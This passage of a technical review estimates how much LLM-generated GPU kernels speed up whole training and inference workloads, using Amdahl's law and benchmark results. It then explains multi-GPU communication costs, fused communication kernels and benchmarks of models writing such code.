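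In September 2026, *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* reported such shares for seven workloads on A100 GPUs. The researchers timed every kernel and grouped them by name. They classed FlashAttention and the matrix multiplications and convolutions from NVIDIA's libraries as already optimal. They considered simpler operations "addressable", meaning a generated kernel could plausibly beat the existing one. These include normalization, softmax, sums and embedding lookups, which fetch rows from a large table. The rest was mostly copying and rearranging data.

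In the last column of the table, the researchers project how much running time generated kernels would save. DLRM is a standard design for recommender systems, which choose the posts or ads a user sees.

| Workload | Addressable | Already optimal | Projected saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| DLRM, inference | 58.2% | 37.4% | 8.63% |
| DLRM, training | 41.9% | 32.5% | 6.21% |
| ResNet-50, inference | 46.1% | 36.8% | – |
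| ResNet-50, training | 55.3% | 29.0% | – |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B, inference | 16.8% | 79.8% | 2.49% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B, training | 16.1% | 64.4% | 2.39% |
| Llama 70B (distilled from R1), inference | 8.9% | 85.9% | 1.32% |

The addressable share was smallest for the largest language model, where four matrix multiplication kernels took 82.8% of the time. Training the 14-billion-parameter model offered no more room for speedup than running it. The optimizer step, which updates the weights, took 18.2% of training time. It has to move 88 GB, which takes about 59 ms at a realistic memory speed, and the existing kernel already took 56 ms.

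The researchers projected the savings by multiplying the addressable share by the fraction of tasks on which generated kernels beat PyTorch's fastest option, and then by the fraction of time a typical winning kernel saves. They wrote 12 recommender tasks for this purpose, and the generated kernels won on five, with a median speedup of 1.552. For DLRM inference, the projected saving is 58.2% × 41.7% × (1 − 1/1.552), or 8.6%.

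The projections for the language models are about twice as high as they should be. The researchers say they used each domain's own win rate and speedup, but the table's figures can be reproduced only by using the recommender results in every row. With the 37.0% win rate and 1.235 median speedup that they measured on KernelBench, the three language-model workloads would save between 0.6% and 1.2%, which fits the "roughly 1%" in the paper's summary.

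The recommender figure is also uncertain because a single embedding kernel takes 37.4% of DLRM's inference time. If an agent made that kernel 1.552 times as fast, it would cut inference time by 13%. If the agent failed on that kernel but achieved the same speedup on every other addressable kernel, the saving would be 7.4%. An average win rate from 12 tasks isn't enough to predict which will happen.

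All the projections depend on the assumption that nobody can improve the kernels classed as already optimal. They also count only replacements for single operations, so they leave out any speedup an agent might get by fusing a matrix multiplication with the steps after it.

### Kernels inside whole models

*FastKernels*, written almost entirely by researchers at Snowflake, Carnegie Mellon University and UC San Diego, tests generated kernels by putting them into complete models and timing the result. Its 384 tasks come from 47 model designs, and the baselines are production kernels. Larger tasks are built from smaller ones. For instance, a task for a whole Transformer layer calls the attention module from another task, and that module calls simpler operations.

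This structure lets the researchers test how kernels work together. A layer kernel tested alone calls only production modules, while in the combined test it calls modules that the same agent wrote. Of the 71 layer kernels that were correct and at least as fast as production code when tested alone, 26 gave wrong results in the combined test. Some others became slower. For example, the speedup from Claude Code's kernel for the main part of YOLOv10, an object-detection model, fell from 30.3x to 7.2x.

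Such failures can happen because an agent that works on each task separately never sees its new modules in use. When the researchers had the agents write the small kernels first and build the larger ones on top of them, the number of correct winning layer kernels rose from 45 to 80.

They then installed each agent's winning kernels in 11 models on B200 GPUs. With five agents and two sets of kernels per agent, that made 110 installations, of which only 22 ran correctly without changes. Most of the failures with a known cause were crashes on input sizes that the kernel tests hadn't covered, or conflicts with torch.compile. A few kernels passed every test but ruined the model's output, including one set that made an image generator produce only texture.

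The researchers removed the kernels that caused trouble and timed what was left. The table shows the results for kernels the agents wrote separately. KDA and AKO are scaffolds used for successful entries in the MLSys kernel contest, and Dr. Kernel is a model trained with reinforcement learning.

| Agent | Speedup of layer kernels alone | Models that ran correctly | Speedup of those models |
|---|---|---|---|
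| AKO | 6.48 | 7 of 11 | 1.15 |
| Claude Code | 4.74 | 6 of 11 | 1.09 |
| KDA | 3.05 | 11 of 11 | 1.13 |
| Codex | 2.92 | 5 of 11 | 0.96 |
| Dr. Kernel | 0.97 | 9 of 11 | 0.98 |

The largest gains came where the new kernels replaced code that took up most of the running time. For example, YOLOv10 ran 2.2 times as fast, and OpenFold3, which predicts protein structures, ran 1.7 times as fast. Language models stayed within 6% of their original speed, which is consistent with Amdahl's law if libraries already handle most of their work efficiently.

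Kernel scores also ranked the agents wrongly. Claude Code's layer kernels were much faster than KDA's, but KDA's kernels worked in every model, while Claude Code's worked in about half. KDA uses the same Claude model and adds planning and review, so the scaffold explains the difference. These results weaken even the narrow reading of the Stanford lab's claim, because many kernels that are faster when tested alone are not yet practical. But *FastKernels* covers only inference, so it doesn't measure how generated kernels affect training.

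### Swapping kernels in a live serving engine

Installing a new kernel usually means editing the serving engine, the software that runs the model. *FlashInfer-Bench* (Xing, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that makes the swap automatically. Before the engine starts, the tool uses recorded test results to list the fastest sufficiently accurate kernel for each operation and input size. While the engine is running, the tool intercepts each call and runs the kernel listed for that input, or the original kernel if none is listed. The tool works with the engines vLLM and SGLang.

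To measure the cost of the lookup, Xing and colleagues had the tool replace a kernel with itself. Requests took at most 0.8% longer. They then tried two generated kernels for a normalization step in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Both were slower than the original, which comes from FlashInfer, a library of expert-written kernels. With 64 requests at a time, the results were:

| Kernel | Kernel time | Time per request |
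|---|---|---|
| FlashInfer | 0.0112 ms | 934 ms |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0160 ms | 939 ms |
| GPT-5 | 0.0247 ms | 1,055 ms |

Xing and colleagues present this as evidence that kernel gains carry over to the whole system. Slower kernels did make requests slower in the test, but none of the generated kernels tested improved on the original. Kernel time also can't fully explain the delays. Compared with FlashInfer's kernel, GPT-5's added 2.8 times as much time per call as Gemini's, but 24 times as much time per request. Launch overhead may explain some of that difference. Noise may too, since each figure is an average of only four requests.

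The experiment shows that once someone has a good kernel, installing it can take little work. The generated kernels came from 2025 models, and stronger models might do better.

### One percent of Gemini's training time

The clearest public result for a large training run is in Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), which describes an agent that uses Gemini models and evolutionary search to improve programs. The agent found a better way to divide a large matrix multiplication into smaller pieces, which made one kernel in Gemini's training 23% faster and cut total training time by 1%.

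Amdahl's law gives the share of the time that this kernel must have taken. If 23% faster means a speedup of 1.23, then

p × (1 − 1/1.23) = 0.01

so p is 0.01/0.187, or about 5%. The 1% is a rounded figure, and anything between 0.5% and 1.5% would fit it, so the true share could be roughly 3% to 8%. Even an infinitely fast version of this kernel would probably have saved only about 5%.

A 1% saving is still worth having, because it comes to $1 million on a $100 million training run, and later runs that use the same kernel save money too. Google DeepMind also reports that AlphaEvolve cut kernel optimization from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments.

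The result also casts doubt on the label "already optimal", which the September 2026 projections use for matrix multiplications like this one. If agents could make all of the already-optimal kernels in the Qwen training workload 1.23 times as fast, training time would fall by 12%, far more than they could save by speeding up the addressable kernels. There is little reason to expect such a speedup on NVIDIA's GPUs, because the libraries there are very well tuned and Google's result, which came from its own software, may not carry over. But even a small improvement to the already-optimal kernels would save more time than a large improvement to the rest.

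AlphaEvolve also made an implementation of FlashAttention up to 32.5% faster. Google DeepMind does not report how this affected the speed of a whole model.

### Meta's advertising models

Meta's engineering blog post *KernelEvolve* (2026) reports larger gains. KernelEvolve is an agent that searches through hundreds of versions of a kernel, and Meta uses it for the models that choose which ads to show. The agent raised the training throughput of one ads model by over 25% on MTIA, Meta's own AI chip. On NVIDIA GPUs, it raised the inference throughput of another model by over 60%, compared with a version that already used torch.compile and NVIDIA's libraries.

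A 25% rise in throughput means the same work takes 20% less time. If the new kernels account for the whole gain, the kernels they replaced must have taken more than 20% of the training time. If the new ones are also twice as fast, the old ones took 40%. The 60% rise in inference throughput cuts the time by 37.5%. Both reductions are far above the 6 to 9% projected for DLRM. Meta's models contain many custom operations that no library covers, and engineers have had less time to tune kernels for a new chip like MTIA, so there was probably more to gain.

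*KernelEvolve* (2025), the paper on the system, lists speedups of 1.2 to 17 times over PyTorch for kernels in production use. The gain again depends on the baseline. For one convolution in 16-bit numbers, the new kernel was 1.7 to 2.3 times as fast as PyTorch's direct version across six input sizes. Engineers commonly rearrange the data first to make the convolution faster, and the new kernel was 1.2 to 1.6 times as fast as that version.

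KernelEvolve also wrote correct kernels for all 250 KernelBench tasks. This somewhat supports the Stanford lab's claim, since one system did well both on the benchmark and in production. But a perfect score doesn't show whether a given model will gain 60% or nothing.

Some of a new kernel's value to Meta has little to do with speed. Meta's ads models use more than 200 operations to prepare data, such as sorting numbers into ranges. If one of these operations has no kernel for a new chip, Meta may have to run that stage on separate CPU servers, which adds 10 to 20 ms of network delay to requests that must finish within 100 ms. It may also have to postpone the launch. Even a slow kernel avoids these problems, and Amdahl's law doesn't capture the benefit because the operation may take almost none of the running time.

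According to the paper, an expert needs two to eight weeks to write and tune a kernel for one type of chip. Few companies would spend that long on an operation that only one model uses. Meta says its agent does the work in hours, so many small improvements that did not justify an engineer's time could now be worth making.

### Who chooses what to optimize

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update a year after the first announcement, mentions two more cases of faster training. The payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest Transformer models, and the chemistry software company Schrödinger trained and ran models of the forces between atoms about four times as fast. By Amdahl's law, the changes must have affected at least half of the running time at Klarna and three quarters at Schrödinger. Google DeepMind doesn't say whether AlphaEvolve changed kernels,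 the models themselves or something else. Klarna's model also improved in quality, which a faster kernel for the same calculation would not normally cause.

In the deployments for which we know how the work was divided, people chose what the agent worked on. At Meta, an engineer names the operation, the chip and the performance goal before the search begins. *FastKernels* gave its agents a list of operations to speed up. *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) reports that when agents were used in a kernel contest, people set the objective, the constraints and the rules for accepting a kernel. They also sent the agents to look for reference code and switched between GPT and Claude models when progress stalled. The agents wrote the kernels, interpreted the profiler's output and suggested further experiments.

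In KernelBench, a model chooses which operations to optimize, but only among those in one short file. An engineer has to make this choice for the whole system, where the best target may not be a kernel. For example, AlphaEvolve also found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources worldwide. Training Gemini uses only part of those resources, so the scheduling rule probably saves more computing than the 1% cut in Gemini's training time.

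## What work does communication between GPUs add?

A large training run divides its work among hundreds or thousands of GPUs, which must exchange results at every step. If the GPUs spend much of the step waiting for data, a faster kernel may save no time.

### Ways to divide the work

A single GPU has too little memory and is too slow to train a large model. The weights of a model with 70 billion parameters take 140 GB in BF16, while an H100 has 80 GB. Training also needs memory for the gradients, which the optimizer uses to adjust the weights. Even with enough memory, an H100 that sustained 400 TFLOP/s would need about 33 years to train the model on a trillion tokens, at roughly six operations per parameter per token.

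Engineers divide the work among GPUs in five main ways and often combine them. One of these, expert parallelism, applies only to mixture-of-experts models, whose layers contain many small networks called experts. Each token goes to only a few experts.

| Kind of parallelism | What each GPU gets | What the GPUs exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Data | a copy of the model and part of the training data | gradients, by all-reduce, once per step |
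| Tensor | part of each weight matrix | inputs and outputs, by all-gather, reduce-scatter or all-reduce, in every layer |
| Pipeline | some of the layers | the output of one group of layers, sent directly to the GPU with the next group |
| Expert | some of the experts | tokens, by all-to-all, before and after the experts |
| Sequence | part of each text | attention data, by all-to-all or around a ring |

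Tensor parallelism needs fast communication because the next operation often can't start until data arrives from other GPUs. Engineers usually keep it within a node, where the links are fastest. Pipeline parallelism needs less communication, but GPUs with later layers sit idle until the first results reach them.

*MegaScale-MoE* (Jin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes how ByteDance combined these methods to train a 352-billion-parameter model on 1,440 GPUs. Within each node of eight GPUs, it used sequence parallelism for attention and expert parallelism for the experts. It divided the layers into 15 groups, one per node, and ran 12 copies of this arrangement on different data.

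### What the collective operations do

In a collective operation, every GPU in a group takes part in the exchange. Programs usually call these operations from NCCL, NVIDIA's communication library. The table applies the definitions in NVIDIA's *Collective Operations* to an example in which four GPUs hold four numbers each.

| | GPU 0 | GPU 1 | GPU 2 | GPU 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 10, 20, 30, 40 | 100, 200, 300, 400 | 1000, 2000, 3000, 4000 |
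| After all-reduce | 1111, 2222, 3333, 4444 | the same | the same | the same |
| After reduce-scatter | 1111 | 2222 | 3333 | 4444 |
| After all-to-all | 1, 10, 100, 1000 | 2, 20, 200, 2000 | 3, 30, 300, 3000 | 4, 40, 400, 4000 |

All-reduce adds up the GPUs' numbers in each position and gives every GPU all the sums. Reduce-scatter calculates the same sums but gives each GPU only one of them. All-gather copies what each GPU holds to all the others, so a reduce-scatter followed by an all-gather gives the same result as an all-reduce. In an all-to-all, each GPU sends a different number to each of the others, without adding anything up.

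Many data-parallel runs split the all-reduce into a reduce-scatter and an all-gather to save memory. After the reduce-scatter, each GPU updates only its own share of the weights, and the all-gather then distributes the new weights.

### The cost of a ring all-reduce

NCCL often performs an all-reduce by arranging the GPUs in a ring, in which each GPU sends data only to the next one. In the example, GPU 0 sends its 1 to GPU 1, which adds 10 and sends 11 to GPU 2. GPU 2 adds 100 and sends 111 to GPU 3, which adds 1000 and has the full sum. The GPUs add up the numbers in the other three positions in the same way at the same time, starting each sum at a different GPU. After three steps, each GPU has one complete sum, and in three more steps the GPUs pass these sums around the ring until every GPU has all four.

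With n GPUs and D bytes of gradients, each GPU divides its data into n pieces. It sends n − 1 pieces while the GPUs calculate the sums and another n − 1 while they distribute them:

data sent per GPU = 2(n − 1)/n × D

AWS gives a factor of (n − 1)/n, half as much, for reduce-scatter, all-gather and all-to-all.

A model with 8 billion parameters has 16 GB of gradients in BF16. In an all-reduce across eight GPUs, each GPU sends 2 × 7/8 × 16 = 28 GB. If the GPUs are H100s in the same node, each can send 450 GB/s over NVLink, and the all-reduce takes at least 62 ms. If each GPU is in a different node and has its own 400 Gb/s network card, it can send only 50 GB/s, and the all-reduce takes at least 560 ms.

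Some hardware can reduce this traffic. In Sul, Lim and colleagues' *One Kernel for All Your GPUs*, the switch that connects the GPUs in a node adds their data together. Each GPU sends its data once and receives the sum, so it sends 16 GB, which takes 36 ms, instead of 28 GB.

Every step around the ring also has a fixed delay, a, however little data it carries. If L is the link's bandwidth, the total time is

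time = 2(n − 1) × (a + D/(nL))

*Demystifying NCCL* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports a delay of about 6 microseconds per step for large transfers. With eight GPUs, the 14 steps add about 84 microseconds, which hardly matters in a transfer that takes 62 ms. But in a 1 MB all-reduce, moving the data takes only 4 microseconds, so the delay accounts for almost all of the time.

For small transfers, NCCL can use a method with a delay of about 1 microsecond. It sends a 4-byte flag with every 4 bytes of data, so the receiver can immediately detect when the data is ready. The flags and the route the data takes limit this method to 25–50% of the peak bandwidth, but for 1 MB on eight GPUs it would cut the total time from 88 microseconds to between 22 and 30.

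The delay also grows with the size of the ring. On 1,024 GPUs, each GPU would send 32 GB instead of 28, but the delay for large transfers would rise to 12 ms. NCCL can arrange the GPUs as a tree instead, which needs far fewer steps in a row. Hu and colleagues decided against giving general formulas for running time because too much depends on how the GPUs are connected, so these figures are rough estimates.

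### Exposed communication

GPUs can often compute while they exchange data. In data parallelism, the backward pass produces the last layer's gradients first, and the GPUs can exchange those while they work on the earlier layers. Exposed communication is the communication time during which a GPU has no computation to do:

exposed time = communication time − computation time that overlaps with it

Suppose that a training step has 400 ms of computation, all of which can overlap with the all-reduce of 16 GB.

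| | Within a node | Between nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Communication | 62 ms | 560 ms |
| Exposed communication | 0 ms | 160 ms |
| Whole step with overlap | 400 ms | 560 ms |
| Whole step without overlap | 462 ms | 960 ms |

In practice some communication within the node would remain exposed, because the first layer's gradients aren't ready until the backward pass ends. If the model has 32 layers of equal size, exchanging that layer's gradients takes about 2 ms.

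Now suppose better kernels cut the computation to 200 ms. The step within a node then takes 200 ms, half as long as before, but the step between nodes still takes 560 ms because the network was already the limit.

### Adding the link to the roofline bound

On one GPU, the roofline bound is the larger of the time for arithmetic and the time for moving data to and from main memory. If the kernel also has to send C bytes over a link with bandwidth L, the bound becomes

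shortest time = the largest of F/P, B/W and C/L

An H100 can perform 295 BF16 operations in the time it takes to access a byte of main memory, 2,200 in the time it takes to send a byte over NVLink, and 19,800 in the time it takes to send one over the 50 GB/s network.

*ParallelKittens* (Sul, Arora and colleagues, 2025) uses the link term to predict when a matrix multiplication can hide a reduce-scatter. Each output number takes K multiplications and about as many additions, or 2K operations, and the GPU then sends the result as two bytes. At P operations per second, the arithmetic takes 2K/P seconds. At L bytes per second, the sending takes 2/L seconds. The arithmetic can therefore hide the sending if K is at least P/L, which is about 2,200 on H100s with NVLink.

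They tested this on eight H100s with an output matrix of 32,768 by 32,768 numbers.

| K | Multiplication alone | With reduce-scatter | Exposed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 2.07 ms | 6.48 ms | 68% |
| 1,024 | 2.92 ms | 6.61 ms | 56% |
| 2,048 | 5.57 ms | 7.53 ms | 26% |
| 4,096 | 11.78 ms | 11.83 ms | under 1% |
| 8,192 | 23.29 ms | 25.33 ms | 8% |

The results fit the prediction well up to a K of 4,096. For the two smallest values, the total is about 6.5 ms even though one multiplication has twice as much arithmetic as the other. A faster multiplication kernel would help little there. The formula doesn't explain the 8% at the largest K, which might come from competition for the GPU's resources.

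Tensor parallelism can make communication harder to hide as the number of GPUs grows. Splitting a multiplication with a K of 16,384 across eight GPUs leaves each with a K of 2,048, which is below the threshold.

New hardware has made the problem worse. Sul and colleagues calculate that from the A100 to the B200, BF16 arithmetic became 7.2 times as fast and main memory 5.1 times as fast, but NVLink became only 3 times as fast and connections between nodes only twice as fast.

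### Communication's share of training time

Later work often cites two figures from ByteDance researchers. Jin and colleagues report that communication took 43.6% of the forward pass and 32% of the whole training time for one of the company's mixture-of-experts models. In *Comet*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) found that communication took an average of 47% of the forward pass for several popular mixture-of-experts models on eight H800s. The H800 is a version of the H100 with less than half the NVLink bandwidth.

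*CommBench* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites the 43.6% correctly but describes the 47%, which is an average over forward passes, as a maximum for "end-to-end model execution time". The confusion is understandable, because Comet's abstract says communication can take 47% of "the entire model execution", and only its introduction explains what the figure measures.

These figures aren't estimates for training in general, because they come from models with unusually heavy communication and both papers use them to argue for a new system. The 32% figure is the most useful for judging what kernels can save, because it covers a whole training run. If none of that communication overlapped with computation, kernels that halved the computation time would make training about 1.5 times as fast, and communication would take almost half of the new training time.

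Engineers can also reduce the amount of data that GPUs send. Jin and colleagues split the experts of their 352-billion-parameter model across eight GPUs and sent each token to three experts. By their formulas, expert parallelism then sends 3/8 as much data as tensor parallelism. They also exchanged gradients in 16 bits instead of 32, which halves the traffic. A ring would have rounded the partial sums at every step, so they sent the 16-bit gradients by all-to-all and added them in 32 bits. In a test with a 7-billion-parameter model, the training loss was nearly identical to that of the 32-bit version.

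### Streams, chunks and fused kernels

The easiest way to overlap communication with computation is to put them on separate streams. This suits the gradient exchange in data parallelism, because the GPU has other layers to work on. But in the forward pass, the GPU often has nothing to do until the data arrives. For example, an expert in a mixture-of-experts model can't process a token that is still on another GPU.

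Dividing the data into chunks helps in that case. Suppose receiving the tokens takes 6 ms and processing them takes 10 ms. Done one after the other, the two steps take 16 ms. With two chunks, the GPU can process the first while the second arrives, and the total falls to 13 ms. With four chunks, it falls to 11.5 ms.

Smaller chunks are less efficient to compute, though. An H100 has 132 SMs, so if each SM handles one tile at a time, a multiplication with 264 tiles takes two rounds. If an engineer divides it into three chunks of 88 tiles and runs them in turn, the multiplication takes three rounds, and 44 SMs are idle in each. Every chunk also needs its own kernel launches, and its computation can't start until the whole chunk has arrived.

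A fused kernel avoids much of this waste by communicating and computing in the same kernel. A thread block can send its output tile to another GPU as soon as the tile is finished, while other blocks continue to compute. When the kernel is receiving data, each block waits only for what its own tile needs. Comet sorts the tokens so that the kernel starts with those already on the GPU while the rest are still arriving. Zhang and colleagues report that Comet made single mixture-of-experts layers 1.96 times as fast and whole models 1.71 times as fast on average, compared with other systems.

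In training, Jin and colleagues' fused kernels ran 1.2 to 4.7 times as fast as separate communication and computation, but they shortened the whole training step by only 7.1–12.9%. Amdahl's law again explains the difference, because the fused operations account for only part of the step's time.

### Choosing how to move the data

ParallelKittens is a library from Stanford for writing fused kernels that run on several GPUs. It builds on ThunderKittens, the same group's library for single-GPU kernels. Programmers can move data over NVLink in three ways. The copy engine, a separate unit, moves large blocks of memory on command from the CPU. The tensor memory accelerator (TMA) in each SM can transfer a whole tile after a single thread starts it. Threads can read and write another GPU's memory with ordinary instructions, passing the data through their registers.

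| | Copy engine | TMA | Register instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of NVLink's peak bandwidth, H100 | 82% | 78% | 76% |
| Share of NVLink's peak bandwidth, B200 | 81% | 74% | 70% |
| Transfer size for efficient use | 256 MB | 2 KB | 128 bytes |
| SMs needed to fill the link, B200 | none | about 15 | about 76 |
| Can use the switch to add numbers | no | no | yes |

The copy engine works well for large transfers because it leaves every SM free to compute, but it handles small ones badly because the CPU has to start each transfer separately. According to *Syncopate* (Qiang, Guan and colleagues, 2026), each start takes 2 to 3 microseconds, about as long as NVLink needs to carry 1 MB. TMA suits transfers of single tiles. Register instructions take up about half of a B200's SMs, but they are the only one of the three methods that can make the switch add up numbers from different GPUs.

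The programmer also has to decide which SMs do the communication. If every SM does some, all the tensor cores keep working, and threads can signal each other within an SM in about 64 nanoseconds, compared with 832 between SMs. Sharing the communication this way works when the kernel sends its results in the order it calculates them. For a matrix multiplication followed by a reduce-scatter, it was 1.2 times as fast as giving the communication to separate SMs.

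For a multiplication followed by an all-reduce, separate SMs were 3.62 times as fast. They could wait until all eight GPUs had finished a tile and then have the switch add up the results, which greatly reduced the traffic. Separate SMs also help when many thread blocks need the same data from another GPU. A GPU doesn't keep that data in its own L2 cache, so each block would have to fetch it separately over NVLink. With separate SMs, a few can copy the data once into local memory for all the blocks to use.

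Sul and colleagues report that ParallelKittens achieved speedups of up to 2.33 for data and tensor parallelism, 4.08 for sequence parallelism and 1.22 for expert parallelism. For the matrix multiplications used in data and tensor parallelism, its kernels were 1.06 to 1.68 times as fast as code that used NVIDIA's libraries without overlapping communication and computation. The 2.33 speedup was over Flux, a set of hand-written fused kernels. Since the gain over the code without overlap was never above 1.68, Flux must have been slower than that code in the case where ParallelKittens was 2.33 times as fast as Flux. ParallelKittens ran at 0.92 to 1.22 times the speed of Comet's hand-written kernels.

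The simplicity of the code may be a more important result. Each kernel needed fewer than 50 lines of GPU code beyond a single-GPU version. The library's makers say the software company Cursor is adopting it for training, but they tested it only within one node.

### Automatic tuning and several nodes

Syncopate automates more of this work. A programmer supplies a Triton kernel for one GPU, a few annotations and a plan for the communication. The compiler produces the fused version, then tries different chunk sizes, transfer methods, numbers of SMs and tile orders, and keeps the fastest combination.

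A chunk in Syncopate can contain many tiles, so the compiler can send more data at once without splitting the computation into separate kernels. For a multiplication followed by an all-reduce, the best chunks were about 128 MB. Bigger chunks left too little to overlap, and smaller chunks added too much overhead.

Qiang and colleagues report an average speedup of 1.3x and a maximum of 4.7x. For multiplications with an all-gather or reduce-scatter, Syncopate reached 99.8% of the speed of the best hand-tuned kernels on four GPUs and 104% on eight. An ordinary search program can therefore do some of the tuning that might seem to need an expert or an AI agent. People still supply the kernel and often the communication plan, and the researchers leave support for several nodes to future work.

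*mKernel* (Mao, 2026) presents fused kernels that work across nodes. Normally the CPU manages network transfers and launches separate kernels for computation and communication. In mKernel, one kernel runs throughout the operation. Some SMs compute, others exchange data over NVLink, and others use RDMA to write directly to the memory of GPUs in other nodes. The programmer can change how many SMs do each job.

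The five kernels in mKernel cover the main kinds of communication between GPUs, including all-to-all for mixture-of-experts models and ring attention for long texts. Mao tested them on two nodes with eight H200s each and was still working on larger tests. The two-node tests can check that the method works over a network, but sixteen GPUs are too few to show how it would perform on thousands.

### New ways to fail

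A bug on one GPU can stop all the others. NVIDIA warns that a program may hang, crash or corrupt data unless every GPU in a group calls a collective operation with the same amount of data and the same number format. Large runs have many overlapping groups, for example one for tensor parallelism and another for data parallelism. If a program uses the wrong group, it may add up the wrong gradients without an error message.

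The order of the operations matters too. Pan (2023) considers two GPUs that both have to run collectives A and B. If each GPU can run only one collective at a time, and GPU 0 starts A while GPU 1 starts B, they deadlock because each is waiting for the other to join. If both GPUs have room to run A and B together, the program finishes normally, but a command that makes a GPU wait for A before it starts B would bring the deadlock back.

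Such a bug can pass a test and appear later. An older version of *Creating a Communicator*, a page of NVIDIA's NCCL manual, warns that simultaneous operations may work as long as they fit on the GPU together, but could fail if NCCL needs more thread blocks. The current version describes an option, added in NCCL 2.26, that makes operations run in the order the CPU issues them. The programmer still has to make sure this order is right.

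Fused kernels add the risk of data races between GPUs. A kernel must not read a tile before it has fully arrived, and the sender must not reuse the tile's memory until the receiver has finished with it. NCCL handles the signals that enforce this order, but a programmer writing a fused kernel has to add them. If one is missing, the kernel may give correct results on a fast, idle link and wrong ones when the network is busy. A kernel that waits for a signal that never comes will hang. Ma and colleagues saw both a hang and a read of uninitialized data when language models wrote similar signals between threads on a single GPU.

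Communication can also slow down the computation that is supposed to hide it. NCCL divides a large transfer into channels, and each channel occupies an SM. If the 62 ms all-reduce uses 16 of an H100's 132 SMs, it takes away the equivalent of about 8 ms of the GPU's computing time, even though the transfer is completely hidden. Using more SMs may make the transfer faster when an engineer times it alone, but it leaves fewer for the computation. A link can also become congested when several GPUs write to it, so Jin and colleagues changed the order of the tiles to spread out the traffic. Qiang and colleagues found that the best number of SMs for communication changed with the size of the model, so engineers may have to tune it again for each model.

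## How well do models write communication code?

Before 2026, nearly all kernel benchmarks used a single GPU, so they didn't test whether a model can write code that moves data between GPUs without hangs or wrong results. Three studies from 2026 do. Two are benchmarks from June, *ParallelKernelBench* (Chan, Paek and colleagues, 2026) and *CommBench* (Ma and colleagues, 2026). The third, *CUCo* (Varadharajan, Hu and colleagues, 2026), appeared in March and describes agents that redesign a program so that its communication and computation overlap. With one attempt per task, the best model solved 32% of the tasks in ParallelKernelBench and 57% in CommBench. When models could revise their code, the best results were 40% and 66%.

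| Study | What the model starts from | GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| ParallelKernelBench | working PyTorch and NCCL code | 8 H100s in one node |
| CommBench | an expert's program with its core missing | 8 B300s in one node, plus several nodes of GH200s and of AMD MI325Xs |
| CUCo | a working program that uses NCCL | 2 to 4 A100s in one or two nodes |

The GPU count for ParallelKernelBench is the default setting in *ParallelKernelBench (benchmark)*, the download page for the problems. Ma and colleagues don't report how many nodes they used for the tests across a network.

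### Replacing NCCL with direct transfers

Each of the 87 problems in ParallelKernelBench gives the model a PyTorch function that calls NCCL's collectives and a description of how the GPUs are connected. The model has to replace the function with CUDA code that moves the data over NVLink itself. The code uses symmetric memory, which every GPU allocates in the same way so that a kernel on one GPU can read and write the memory of the others. Many problems come from training software such as Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed, and others come from software for running models or from fields such as 3D rendering.

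Together AI's *ParallelKernelBench* (2026), the fullest account of the results, gives these counts:

| Model | Correct, one attempt | Also faster than NCCL code | Correct, best of three | Also faster than NCCL code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28 | 22 | 36 | 27 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 24 | 12 | 30 | 19 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20 | 12 | 31 | 20 |
| GLM-5.1 | 6 | 2 | 7 | 3 |
| GLM-5.2 | 4 | 1 | 9 | 2 |
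| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

With one attempt per problem, GPT-5.5 solved 28 of the 87 problems (32%) and beat the baseline on 22 (25%). According to the project page, models solved under a third of the problems, and "fewer than a quarter of those" solutions beat the baseline, which would be six kernels at most. But 79% of GPT-5.5's correct kernels were faster than the baseline, so the quarter must refer to all 87 problems.

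Chan and colleagues also put Gemini 3 Pro in an agent loop, where it could compile its code, run the tests, see the timings and revise. The number of correct solutions rose from 24 to 35, and the number faster than the baseline rose from 12 to 26. Three separate attempts had produced only 19 faster solutions. Progress in the loop stopped after about 20 steps. The researchers call the practical gains modest, although the number of faster solutions more than doubled. They report this test only for Gemini, so it's unclear how much the loop would have helped GPT-5.5.

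Success varied widely with the kind of communication. The next table shows how many problems each of the three strongest models solved in one attempt.

| Kind of problem | Problems | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting each text among GPUs | 12 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| A collective operation by itself | 8 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Expert parallelism | 11 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Data parallelism | 18 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
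| Tensor parallelism | 17 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The row for data parallelism includes nine problems in which the GPUs also divide up the weights or the optimizer's data to save memory. Together AI writes that the successes are concentrated in patterns that models have often seen in open-source code, and lists tensor-parallel matrix multiplications among them. No model solved more than 3 of the 17 tensor-parallel problems, so the counts don't support that example. The claim does hold for splitting texts, where each of the three models solved more than half of the problems.

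### A faster kernel that is still far from the limit

One of the problems combines a matrix multiplication with an all-gather. The PyTorch and NCCL version took 320.6 microseconds and a model's kernel took 87.9, a speedup of 3.65 times. The roofline bound, including the time for the link, is 4.99 microseconds. The model's kernel removed 74% of the baseline's excess time over that bound but still took almost 18 times as long as the bound.

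No kernel is likely to get close to 4.99 microseconds, because the bound leaves out fixed delays. In that time, an H100 can send only about 2.2 MB over NVLink. A kernel launch also takes about 5 microseconds, and the seven steps of an NCCL ring on eight GPUs add roughly 7 to 42 microseconds.

According to the conference abstract of *ParallelKernelBench*, more than 90% of the baselines achieve less than half of the hardware's peak utilization. Chan and colleagues take this as evidence that models have a lot of room to improve on them. But the default input is a 1024 by 1024 matrix in BF16, which takes only 2.1 MB, and at that size fixed delays can easily outweigh the transfer time. A large training run often sends gigabytes at a time, and NCCL then wastes a much smaller share of the hardware's capacity. The first version of KernelBench had a similar weakness.

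*Can LLMs Write Fast Multi-GPU Kernels?* (Arora, 2026), a talk by one of the benchmark's creators, attributes many of the speedups to skipping NCCL's extra copies and reading or writing the other GPU's memory directly. This is a real improvement, but it matters most for small transfers.

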